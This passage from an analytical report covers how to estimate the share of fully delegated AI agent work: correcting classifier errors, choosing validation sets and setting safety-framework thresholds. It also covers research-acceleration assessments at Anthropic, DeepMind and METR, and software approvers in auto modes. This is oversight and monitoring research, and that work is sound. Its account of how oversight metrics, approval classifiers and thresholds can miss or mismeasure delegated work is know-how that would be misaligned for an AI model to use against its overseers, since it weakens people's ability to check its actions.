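For the classifier in the example, with a true share of 20 percent, a million logs and 200 validation items of each kind, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00000016, 0.000152 and 0.000032. The square root of their sum is about 0.0136. Dividing by J = 0.75 gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about 3.5 points either way.

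Sampling error from the million logs adds almost nothing to that margin. With 1,000 logs the margin would be 4.8 points, and with 100 million it would still be 3.5. Halving it would take four times as many validation items, 800 of each kind. A company that publishes an automated share to a tenth of a point from millions of conversations therefore overstates its precision, unless it has also labelled many thousands of items by hand.

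Lee and colleagues derive the same variance and add small adjustments for modest samples. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected figure almost never did, except at the few true values where the errors canceled. Lee and colleagues also ran the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The intervals were reliable there too, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

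Choosing a better mix of validation items narrows the margin slightly. In the example, about five sixths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most sessions are human-assisted. Under a rule from Lee and colleagues, the validation set would have about two human-assisted items for each fully delegated one. With the same 400 items, the margin falls from 3.5 points to 3.3.

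If people labelled 400 random sessions and ignored the classifier, their count would have a margin of error of 3.9 points. With a worse classifier, this hand count would be more precise than the corrected figure. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85 for the corrected figure to have the smaller variance at a true share of 50 percent, and above roughly 0.93 at a true share of 10 percent. None of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested as judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

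### Anthropic's 27 percent

The correction also applies to the API study, in which Claude labelled at most 27 percent of tool calls "no human involved". Anthropic found that those labels were nearly always right, but that Claude missed some unsupervised calls.

"Nearly always right" describes precision, while the formula needs specificity, but here high precision implies high specificity. If 98 percent of the "no human" labels were right, the wrong ones would make up 2 percent of 27 percent, or about half a percent of all calls. At least half of all calls presumably did involve a person, so Claude would have mislabelled only about 1 percent of those calls, giving a specificity of about 0.99.

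With specificity close to 1, the correction reduces to p = q/Se. Anthropic's article doesn't give the sensitivity, so the values below are hypothetical.

| Assumed sensitivity | Calls with no human, if 27% had that label | Calls with no human, if 17% did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 28% |

The last column assumes that ten of the 27 points were calls that Claude marked "not inferable". In that column, an unsupervised call marked "not inferable" has to count as a miss when calculating sensitivity. The study is therefore consistent with anything from about a sixth to nearly half of tool calls having no human involved. Checking a few hundred calls by hand and publishing the results would narrow that range more than classifying another million.

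The same reduction can test whether the gap between the simplest tasks, where at most 13 percent of calls had the "no human" label, and the most complex, where at most 33 percent did, comes from Claude seeing supervisors who weren't there. If that explained the whole gap, the true shares would be equal, and sensitivity on simple tasks could be only 13/33 of its value on complex ones. Even if Claude caught every unsupervised call on complex tasks, it would have to miss about 60 percent of them on simple tasks. That is a large difference for one classifier with one set of instructions, so some of the gap is probably real, provided the undecided calls aren't concentrated in the complex tasks.

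### Google DeepMind's growth from 7.5 to 11.9 percent

False alarms matter most when the true share is small, as it is for Google DeepMind's fully delegated pull requests. If a model applied those labels, modest error rates could change the story a good deal:

| Assumption | April | September | Rise in points | September ÷ April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 7.5% | 11.9% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Misses 20% of delegated changes, no false alarms | 9.4% | 14.9% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
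| No misses, 5% false alarms | 2.6% | 7.3% | 4.6 | 2.8 |

In the last row, two thirds of the April figure consists of false alarms, and the true share nearly triples instead of growing by 59 percent. The rise in percentage points hardly changes, because a constant rate of false alarms adds nearly the same amount to both months, and subtracting one month from the other removes almost all of it. Misses shrink the measured rise but don't change the ratio between the months. So "up about four and a half points" is a safer summary of these figures than "up by more than half", at least if the error rates stayed the same from April to September.

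The false-alarm rate can't be much above 7.5 percent, because a higher rate would have produced a larger measured share in April even if DeepMind's staff had delegated nothing that month. But estimating the rate precisely within that range requires a large validation set. With 200 human-assisted pull requests in the set, a corrected share of 2.6 percent would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, so it would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 7,700 human-assisted pull requests.

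### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) presented a newer method that does not use the classifier's error rates. It combines a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions and still gives valid confidence intervals, whatever algorithm made the predictions. They demonstrated it on data from fields including astronomy, genomics and ecology.

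To correct the classifier's measured share, people label a random sample of the sessions it has labeled. The analyst subtracts the human share in the sample from the classifier's share in the sample, then subtracts that difference from the classifier's share across all sessions. Suppose the classifier labels 12.5 percent of a million sessions fully delegated. In a random sample of 400, people label 44 fully delegated (11 percent) and the classifier labels 54 (13.5 percent). The classifier's share is 2.5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected overall share is 12.5 − 2.5, or 10 percent.

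The estimate from the human labels alone would have been 11 percent. The classifier labeled 13.5 percent of the sample as delegated, compared with 12.5 percent overall, so the sample contains somewhat too many sessions that look delegated. The method uses this difference to correct for some of the sampling error.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the classifier:

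corrected share = human share in sample + λ × (classifier share overall − classifier share in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes its variance no greater than that of the human labels alone. The best λ depends on J and approaches zero as J does, so the estimate approaches the one from the human count alone.

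That makes PPI++ more forgiving than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by J. It is also more precise in the running example, with a true share of 20 percent, a very large log and 400 randomly chosen validation sessions:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (0.75) | ±2.6 points |

Prediction-powered inference also works with more than two labels. An analyst could use it to correct the average of a 1-to-5 autonomy rating, like the one in Anthropic's Economic Index, because it requires only human ratings of a random sample.

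### Choosing the validation set

The guarantee depends on the validation set being a random sample of the same sessions. Suppose the true share of fully delegated sessions is 20 percent, but an analyst builds a validation set in which half the sessions are fully delegated, to get plenty of both kinds. The classifier would label 42.5 percent of the validation set fully delegated, 7.5 points too few. Adding 7.5 points to the measured share, which was already correct at 20 percent, gives 27.5 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 20 percent, because it uses only the classifier's error rate on each kind of session. Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation that held the true share at 50 percent and varied the validation set's share from 25 to 75 percent. Of the five methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

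Privacy rules can limit this choice for AI companies. If staff may read only conversations that users submitted as feedback, the company has no random sample, so prediction-powered inference loses its guarantee. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but only if the classifier has the same error rates on submitted conversations as on all the others. That is doubtful if people tend to submit conversations that went unusually well or badly. Asking a random selection of users for permission to read one session each would be better, although some would refuse and those who agreed might differ from them.

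The analyst can also introduce a less obvious error by choosing sessions according to the classifier's labels. Nobody knows which sessions are truly fully delegated before reading them, so an analyst might draw 200 that the classifier labelled fully delegated and 200 that it labelled human-assisted. In the running example, the first batch would contain 160 truly delegated sessions and the second would contain ten. If the analyst pools the batches, the classifier appears to have correctly labelled 160 of 170 delegated sessions, a sensitivity of 94 percent, and 190 of 230 human-assisted ones, a specificity of 83 percent. With those rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula changes the measured share from 20 percent to 3.4 percent.

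The two batches can be used with different arithmetic. Of the sessions labelled fully delegated, 80 percent were fully delegated, as were 5 percent of those labelled human-assisted. Weighting these rates by each group's share of all sessions gives 0.2 × 80 percent + 0.8 × 5 percent = 20 percent, with a margin of 2.7 points. This is close to the best result in the table above and easy to arrange, but like prediction-powered inference, it needs both batches to come from the sessions being measured.

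Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a limit or finished suspiciously fast, which is a good way to find out how a classifier fails. Those runs are harder than average, though, so error rates from them would be too high unless the analyst weights them by how common such runs are. If the items are tool calls from only a few sessions, the analyst should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole sessions.

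### Error rates that differ between kinds of task

Suppose people fully delegate 20 percent of both coding sessions and email sessions. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both, but its specificity is 0.95 on coding and 0.85 on email, perhaps because a preference about tone is harder to spot than a rejected edit. The measured share is then 20 percent for coding and 28 percent for email. If the analyst corrects both shares with the error rates from coding, coding stays at 20 percent and email rises to 31 percent, which widens the gap from 8 points to 11 even though the true shares are equal.

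Pooling the two kinds of task doesn't avoid the problem. If half the validation sessions were about email but only a tenth of real sessions were, the pooled specificity would be 0.90 instead of 0.94. The corrected overall share would then be 15 percent, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected 21 percent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case where a correction using shared error rates ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. Fiedler had other language models grade the answers. One of them, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind,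 with a 95 percent interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma.

Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true difference, and its interval excluded the true value.

Comparisons of automated shares between products, occupations or levels of complexity carry the same risk, because a classifier may well be more accurate on one kind of transcript than another. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group and publishing the difference with its interval. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both groups, but failing to find one doesn't prove that shared rates are safe. On mathematics questions, where Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, the intervals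 for the difference in J included zero, yet the correction with shared rates still put Gemma six to nine points behind. A company that reports ten kinds of task would need 4,000 hand labels to give each its own validation set of 400. A large developer can afford that, and the alternative is to stop ranking the tasks.

### When the classifier is barely better than chance

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the classifier applies the "fully delegated" label equally often to both kinds of session, so the measured share contains no information about the true one. When the sum is just above 1, the correction can be calculated but amplifies every sampling error. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.2, and the margin of error on a true share of 20 percent, with 200 validation items of each kind, grows from 3.5 percentage points to 28.

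A classifier can have a low J even when its overall accuracy is high. If 5 percent of sessions are fully delegated, a classifier that recognises a tenth of them and has no false positives is right 95.5 percent of the time, but its J is only 0.1. Fiedler therefore asks for sensitivity, specificity and J to be reported with intervals beside any corrected figure, along with the size of the validation set and the method used. If J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim, because switching to whichever method gives the most welcome answer would not improve the data.

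Even with a good classifier, correcting the measured share doesn't always improve it. Fiedler cites work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. This happens in the running example when the true share is 20 percent, because the raw figure is already right and the correction can only add noise. An analyst can't know this without a validation set, so it is sensible to publish both figures.

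### When the checker makes the same mistakes

All these methods treat the validation labels as correct. They estimate the share that the checker would have found by labelling every session, so the checker's errors carry over into the estimate.

Suppose the true share is 40 percent and the classifier measures 35 percent. A stronger model supplies the validation labels, but because the two models process transcripts in similar ways, it repeats half of the classifier's misses and half of its false alarms. The stronger model would measure 37.5 percent if it labelled every session, so the corrected estimate is also 37.5 percent. If it repeated all the classifier's mistakes, the classifier would appear perfect on the validation set and the correction would leave the estimate at 35 percent. High agreement between two models could therefore mean that both are right or that both are wrong about the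 same sessions.

Human checkers can also share a classifier's mistakes if they see only the same transcript. Suppose a careful reader of the logs would call 200 sessions in 1,000 fully delegated, but in 50 of them a colleague had steered the agent by editing a shared plan that never entered the log. The reader and the classifier would both miss this, so the corrected share would settle at 20 percent instead of 15, however many sessions people labelled. Asking the people who ran the sessions, or checking the plan's edit history, would reveal the steering.

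Human labels are also noisy. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, but the two annotators in Baumann and colleagues' study disagreed on 6 percent of messages about whether a user had objected. When the true share is low, a false-alarm rate of a few percent among human labellers can distort the measured share as much as the same rate in the classifier. It would make sense to have two people label each validation item independently, with a third resolving disagreements, and to spend most of that effort on sessions that someone has labelled fully delegated.

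## Setting a threshold on the automated share

A company that measures its automated share could decide in advance to act once the share passes a certain level, say 25 percent. It might then review how well people check the agents' work, add safeguards such as requiring approval before irreversible actions, or pause further delegation until it understands the risks better.

No AI developer appears to have published a safety framework with a numerical threshold on the automated share. The closest equivalent is a threshold on the pace of research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace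 and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic then plans to record critical development work and use AI to search for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that could inform such frameworks, including the time researchers spend on oversight and lists of actions that AI systems may take without approval. They recommend using several together because no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Their main concern about oversight is the gap between the amount a company needs and the amount it achieves.

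One way to choose a threshold is to base it on how much delegated work people can review. Suppose a company merges 1,000 code changes a month and its engineers have time to carefully review 250 fully delegated ones. The company could then set the threshold at 25 percent. But if it started merging 2,000 changes a month with the same engineers, they could review only 12.5 percent of the total. A threshold meant to protect review capacity should therefore limit the number of delegated changes as well as their share.

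### An early rule and a late rule

Suppose the company sets the threshold at 25 percent and uses the classifier from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. At a true share of 25 percent, the classifier would correctly label 20 percent of all items as fully delegated and wrongly label another 3.75 percent, for a measured share of 23.75 percent. If the company compared the uncorrected share with the threshold, it would not act until the true share was almost 27 percent.

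Correcting the share removes this bias but leaves a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, given 200 validation items of each kind. The company can choose between two rules for handling that margin. Under an early rule, it acts when the corrected share reaches 21.5 percent, because it can no longer rule out a true share of 25 percent. Under a late rule, it acts only when the corrected share reaches 28.5 percent, because it can then be confident that the true share is above 25 percent. The table gives the chance that a single check would lead the company to act.

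| True share | Early rule (act at 21.5%) | Act at 25% | Late rule (act at 28.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

Google DeepMind's fully delegated share rose by 4.4 points in the five months to September, or 0.88 points a month. At that pace, a company would reach the late rule's trigger about eight months after the early rule's. If the share instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would be rising much faster as it approached 25 percent, and the two triggers would be three months apart.

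More hand labels would also bring the triggers closer together. With 800 validation items of each kind instead of 200, the delay at 0.88 points a month would fall from eight months to four. A company should find out whether it can afford another 1,200 labels before debating which rule to adopt.

### What each mistake costs

If the company acts too early, engineers lose time investigating a problem that doesn't exist, and after a few false alarms they may stop taking the threshold seriously. If it acts too late, delegated work continues for months without safeguards the company had already decided it would need.

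The best trigger depends on how these costs compare. Let P be the probability that the true share has passed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)·F and waiting has an expected cost of P·M, so the company should act when

P > F/(F + M)

If all true shares near 25 percent seemed equally likely before the measurement, a corrected share of 21.5 percent would mean a 2.5 percent probability that the true share was above 25 percent. Acting at that point makes sense only if missing a crossing is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The late rule implies that a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. Few companies would defend either ratio. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at about 22.6 percent.

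The ratio also depends on which action the company takes. A review might occupy three people for a week, while a pause could hold up hundreds. The company could reasonably start a review when the automated share reaches 21.5 percent, then pause further delegation at 28.5 percent unless the review has shown that people are still checking the work properly.

### Checking every week

If a company checks its share every week, it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the true share stays at exactly 25 percent for a year, and the company applies the late rule each week with freshly labelled validation items. Each check has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing that the share is above 25 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.975⁵², or 73 percent. The early rule has the same problem at a true share of 18 percent.

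The standard adjustment divides the 2.5 percent by the number of checks. With 52 checks, this would raise the late rule's trigger from 28.5 to about 31 percent, which adds nearly three months of delay at DeepMind's rate of growth. Acting only after two alarms in a row would cut the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 3 percent without moving the trigger. The company could also check once a quarter, which would lower the risk to about 10 percent. Checking less often would lose little, because a share growing by 0.88 points a month moves by only 0.2 points in a week, far less than the margin of error.

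In practice, a company would probably reuse one validation set every week. Nearly all of the margin comes from the hand labels, so an unlucky set would push the corrected share in the same direction each time. Checking 52 times would therefore add little to the 2.5 percent risk, but waiting for two alarms in a row would give no protection. Managers might also take a year of consistent results as confirmation, even though every result contained the same error. Pooling some new labels with the old ones each week would gradually narrow the margin if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

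### Three assessments of research speed

AI companies watch the automated share partly for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind, METR and Anthropic each published a judgement about research speed itself.

Google DeepMind made what it calls a holistic assessment, which weighs several kinds of evidence instead of comparing one figure with a limit. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, even though the company's delegated share had grown by more than half since April. This doesn't rule out a modest acceleration, especially since the assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research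 could speed up substantially before full automation.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. As of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

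The benchmark evidence is open to other readings. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR warns that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. METR's conclusion also rests on other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

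Anthropic's position changed over the same months. In August it reported publicly that progress had accelerated, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

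On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense because, as Zinner points out, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind the tested models is already finished.

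### Why delegation and research speed can come apart

These findings seem hard to reconcile if the automated share is a measure of research speed. DeepMind's share rose without any clear acceleration, while METR found that Anthropic's research was speeding up mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. A simple calculation shows why both are possible. If agents take over a fraction f of researchers' working time, do that work instantly, and leave the researchers free to spend the time on everything else, then

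speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

If DeepMind's fully delegated pull requests would otherwise have taken 11.9 percent of its researchers' time, delegation would have made research at most about 14 percent faster. The speedup would already have been about 8 percent by April, so the growth since then would have made research only 5 percent faster, which 12 senior staff could easily fail to notice. The true effect is probably smaller, because people tend to delegate quick jobs first.

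The same formula suggests that delegation can't explain most of METR's result. In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research work, measured in human working time. Even if Claude had done that work instantly and without human help, the speed-up would have been about 1.35, well short of two. The formula leaves out extra experiments that nobody would have run without agents, so the limit could be higher. But the simpler explanation is that AI sped up work that people still led. If AI halved the time every task took while people steered all of them, research would go twice as fast with an automated share of zero.

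Individual productivity doesn't translate directly into research speed either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right about the tasks they had in mind, a twelvefold speed-up on 55 percent of the work and none on the rest would only double the overall pace. Similarly, Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

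Delegation can also rise without making research faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes engineering tasks, such as fixing bugs and monitoring experiments, from scientific ones, such as choosing hypotheses and interpreting surprising results. If agents took over all the bug fixing but the team still had to wait three weeks for an experiment to finish, the automated share would rise but the results would arrive no sooner. Toner and colleagues warn that new data on automation may not settle how fast progress will become, because experts interpret the same data using different assumptions about how research works.

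A company worried about the speed of research should therefore set its threshold on speed, as Anthropic did. A threshold on the automated share is better suited to oversight, because someone needs to check delegated work whether or not it speeds up research.

### Fixed numbers or overall judgement

With a fixed threshold, a company commits to a number before knowing the result, and outsiders can later check whether it honored that commitment. Overall judgement can take into account important changes that a single number misses. For example, a threshold on the automated share might never have detected the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Employees can also game a number once something depends on it.

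Mowshowitz objects that holistic assessment depends on the good faith of the people doing it. It works in a company with a strong safety culture that follows the spirit of its rules, but "utterly fails" if the people in charge want only the appearance of safety. Mowshowitz considers the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

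Anthropic's August report supports this objection. "Less than a factor of two" was a defensible summary of an estimate just below two, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it was. However, Anthropic already had a fixed number and lacked only a rule for how certain it had to be. With a benchmark interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it would have met its threshold on observed progress alone under an early rule but not under a late one.

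A company can also rewrite its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for the update, but a threshold constrains a company only if changing it is difficult, or at least public. The company also has to commit to a method of measurement, a margin of error and a rule for acting on the result.

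Such a commitment is harder to check when a company acts on what it expects to happen. Suppose a company needs three months to put its safeguards in place and wants them ready when the share reaches 25 percent. It should start at 22.4 percent if the share grows by 0.88 points a month, but at 19 percent if the share grows by about 10 percent of its current level each month. Both forecasts fit DeepMind's April and September figures equally well, so a company could choose the one that suited it. Publishing the forecast along with the decision would let others test it later. Anthropic has not published a forecast for its November decision or stated in its filing how much acceleration it expects or when.

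For some other risks, DeepMind already uses something close to a rule that triggers early. It said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels of ability in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it added protections in response. It could make its judgement about research speed less vague in the same way, by stating the largest acceleration that its evidence doesn't exclude.

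A company could commit to conducting and publishing a review if the automated share reaches a set threshold, and let the reviewers decide whether to pause. The reviewers could start a review earlier if other evidence worried them, but they could not cancel a required one because the evidence as a whole looked reassuring.

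## Telling real drift from changes in users, tasks and classifiers

When an automated share crosses a threshold, or falls when it was expected to rise, someone has to find out why. People may be delegating more, or the agent may be asking them fewer questions. New users may have arrived, or existing users may be bringing different tasks. The company may have changed a default setting or switched classifiers. Several of these can happen in the same month. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic acknowledged that it could observe only the combined effect of such causes.

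### Newcomers can hide a rise in delegation

Suppose a coding product counts the sessions in which users turn on full auto-approve. New users do so in 20 percent of their sessions in both January and June, while the rate among experienced users rises from 40 to 48 percent. The product also grows quickly over that period, and new users' share of all sessions rises from 50 to 70 percent.

| | Newcomers | Experienced users | All sessions |
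|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions, January | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Auto-approved, January | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of sessions, June | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Auto-approved, June | 20% | 48% | 28.4% |

The total falls by 1.6 points even though neither group became more cautious. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a change into a within-group part and a mix part:

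change in total = sum of (average share of sessions × change in rate) + sum of (average rate × change in share of sessions)

The averages are over the two dates. Newcomers' rate didn't change, so the within-group part, which is the drift, comes entirely from experienced users and equals 0.4 × 8 = +3.2 points. The mix part is 20 × 0.2 = +4 points for newcomers and 44 × (−0.2) = −8.8 points for experienced users, or −4.8 in total. The two parts add up to −1.6. Kitagawa's averages are a compromise between the two dates. With January's mix the drift would be 4.0 points, and with June's it would be 2.4, so it is positive either way.

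Something similar may have happened in Claude Code, where median turn length barely changed while the user base grew rapidly. Anthropic says it would expect this stability because new users are less likely to give Claude full latitude. If so, a flat median could hide longer turns among established users.

Whether new users delegate more or less than experienced ones can depend on the product. The March *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users were. One wave of signups could therefore raise the automated share on Claude.ai and lower the auto-approve rate in Claude Code.

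### Different tasks and different seasons

A change in the mix of tasks can shift the automated share in the same way. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the shares spent operating software, analysing data and writing documents all grew. If people had fully delegated 30 percent of repair sessions and 50 percent of all others throughout, the automated share would have risen from 43.4 to 46.2 percent without anyone changing how they handled either kind of work.

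Some changes in what people use an agent for follow the calendar. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal use makes up around 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Sampling whole weeks removes the weekend effect but not the effect of school terms. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier is safer.

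Tasks can also leave the data. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API. If the work that people delegate most readily moves first, the automated share on Claude.ai falls while people delegate more overall. An analyst who looks only at Claude.ai can't detect this, however finely they divide its tasks. The decomposition has to include both products as groups and measure usage in a unit that means the same thing in each.

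### Following the same people

When users are grouped by experience, the experienced group's average auto-approval rate can fall even if nobody changes their behavior. Every month, some newcomers reach the number of sessions that counts as experienced. If they auto-approve 30 percent of their sessions and the group's average is higher, they lower that average.

A fixed panel avoids mistaking a change in who uses the agent for drift, because it compares only people who were active at both dates. Suppose 1,000 equally active users start the year. Half auto-approve 30 percent of their sessions and half auto-approve 50 percent, for an average of 40 percent. By June, 250 of the users in the 30 percent group have left. The remaining 750 users average 43.3 percent, which looks like drift, but the same users also averaged 43.3 percent in January, so the panel shows no change. The panel provides no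 information about the other 250, who may have left because they disliked how much the agent did on its own.

Panel members also gain experience. To separate the effect of practice from changes that affect everyone, an analyst could compare users who had six months' experience in January with users who had six months' experience in June. But these groups signed up at different times, and early adopters may be unusual. Signup date plus length of use always equals the current date, so no comparison can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

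### When the agent asks less or the default changes

Suppose people correct the agent in 30 of 100 tasks, answer a question that shapes the work in another 30, and leave it alone in the remaining 40, which count as automated. A new model then asks half as many of these questions. The automated share rises from 40 to 55 percent even if users behave as before. Separate counts of questions and corrections would show the cause. They would also help show whether the model was right to ask less, because users should correct it more often if it now guesses badly.

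Real drift is much harder to separate from changes in users when the agent adapts to each user. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that records a user's edits, corrected plans and rejected commands, then adjusts how independently it works. The design responds to a survey of 21 software engineers, whose preferred level of oversight changed over time. If such an agent asks the user less often in June than in January, the drop reflects both the user's preference and the agent's estimate of it.

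The effects of default settings are easier to isolate because the settings change on a known date. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written rules to skip some prompts was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026. This gradual drift came from users' own choices. The switch to auto mode on 14 August should add a sudden step to that drift in the same logs.

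Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers, who can serve as a comparison group. Suppose the share of sessions without permission prompts rose from 40 to 75 percent on plans where auto mode became the default, and from 35 to 39 percent where it stayed optional. The new default would then account for about 31 points of the 35-point rise, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

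### Approvals given by software

In auto mode, an "accept" in a Claude Code log often comes from software, such as a classifier that Anthropic describes as a substitute for a human approver. In October, Anthropic announced it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* as a small model that judges an action before it runs and can open the relevant files first.

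A rejection also no longer necessarily means that a person intervened. When either classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which can often find another way without involving the user. At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included such a rejection. An analyst who counted every rejection as human steering would label all of these sessions human-assisted, even those that nobody was watching.

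*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Users had already been approving nearly every prompt, so much of the increase probably comes from removing pauses that would have ended in approval. The increase is therefore poor evidence that users trust Claude nine times as much. Oversight still changed, because actions that once waited for a user's approval, even a careless one, now run unless the classifier blocks them.

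Similar numbers from different products can describe opposite events. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor interrupts the user at least once in about 7 percent of chats in Auto-review mode. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code is that experienced users interrupt the software in 9 percent of turns. Wang and colleagues warn that entries in uniformly structured logs may not mean the same thing.

Cursor also made Auto-review the default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on. Its newest users may therefore see fewer prompts than people who have used it for years. Anyone comparing the two groups without knowing this could conclude that experience makes developers more cautious.

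To keep these records useful, a company should log whether a person, a saved rule, a permission mode or a classifier made each decision, and which version of the policy applied. It should also start a new data series when a default changes. Switching to manual approval is now better evidence of supervision than an approval click was when every user had to click, because it takes a deliberate choice. For example, one Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand.

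### A new classifier can look like drift

Suppose the true share of fully delegated sessions stays at 10 percent and the classifier's sensitivity stays at 0.80, but an update lowers its specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. Correctly flagged sessions still contribute 8 points to the measured share, but false alarms now contribute 9 points instead of 4.5, so the measured share rises from 12.5 to 17 percent. If the analyst still corrects for the old error rates, the corrected share rises more, from 10 to 16 percent.

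Newer versions of a model don't err in a predictable direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of three models used to score other work. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral gave 93 percent of the items in the main pool the same score, so its scores could barely distinguish them, but it didn't have this problem with code reviews. A company therefore has to test each update on its own labelling task.

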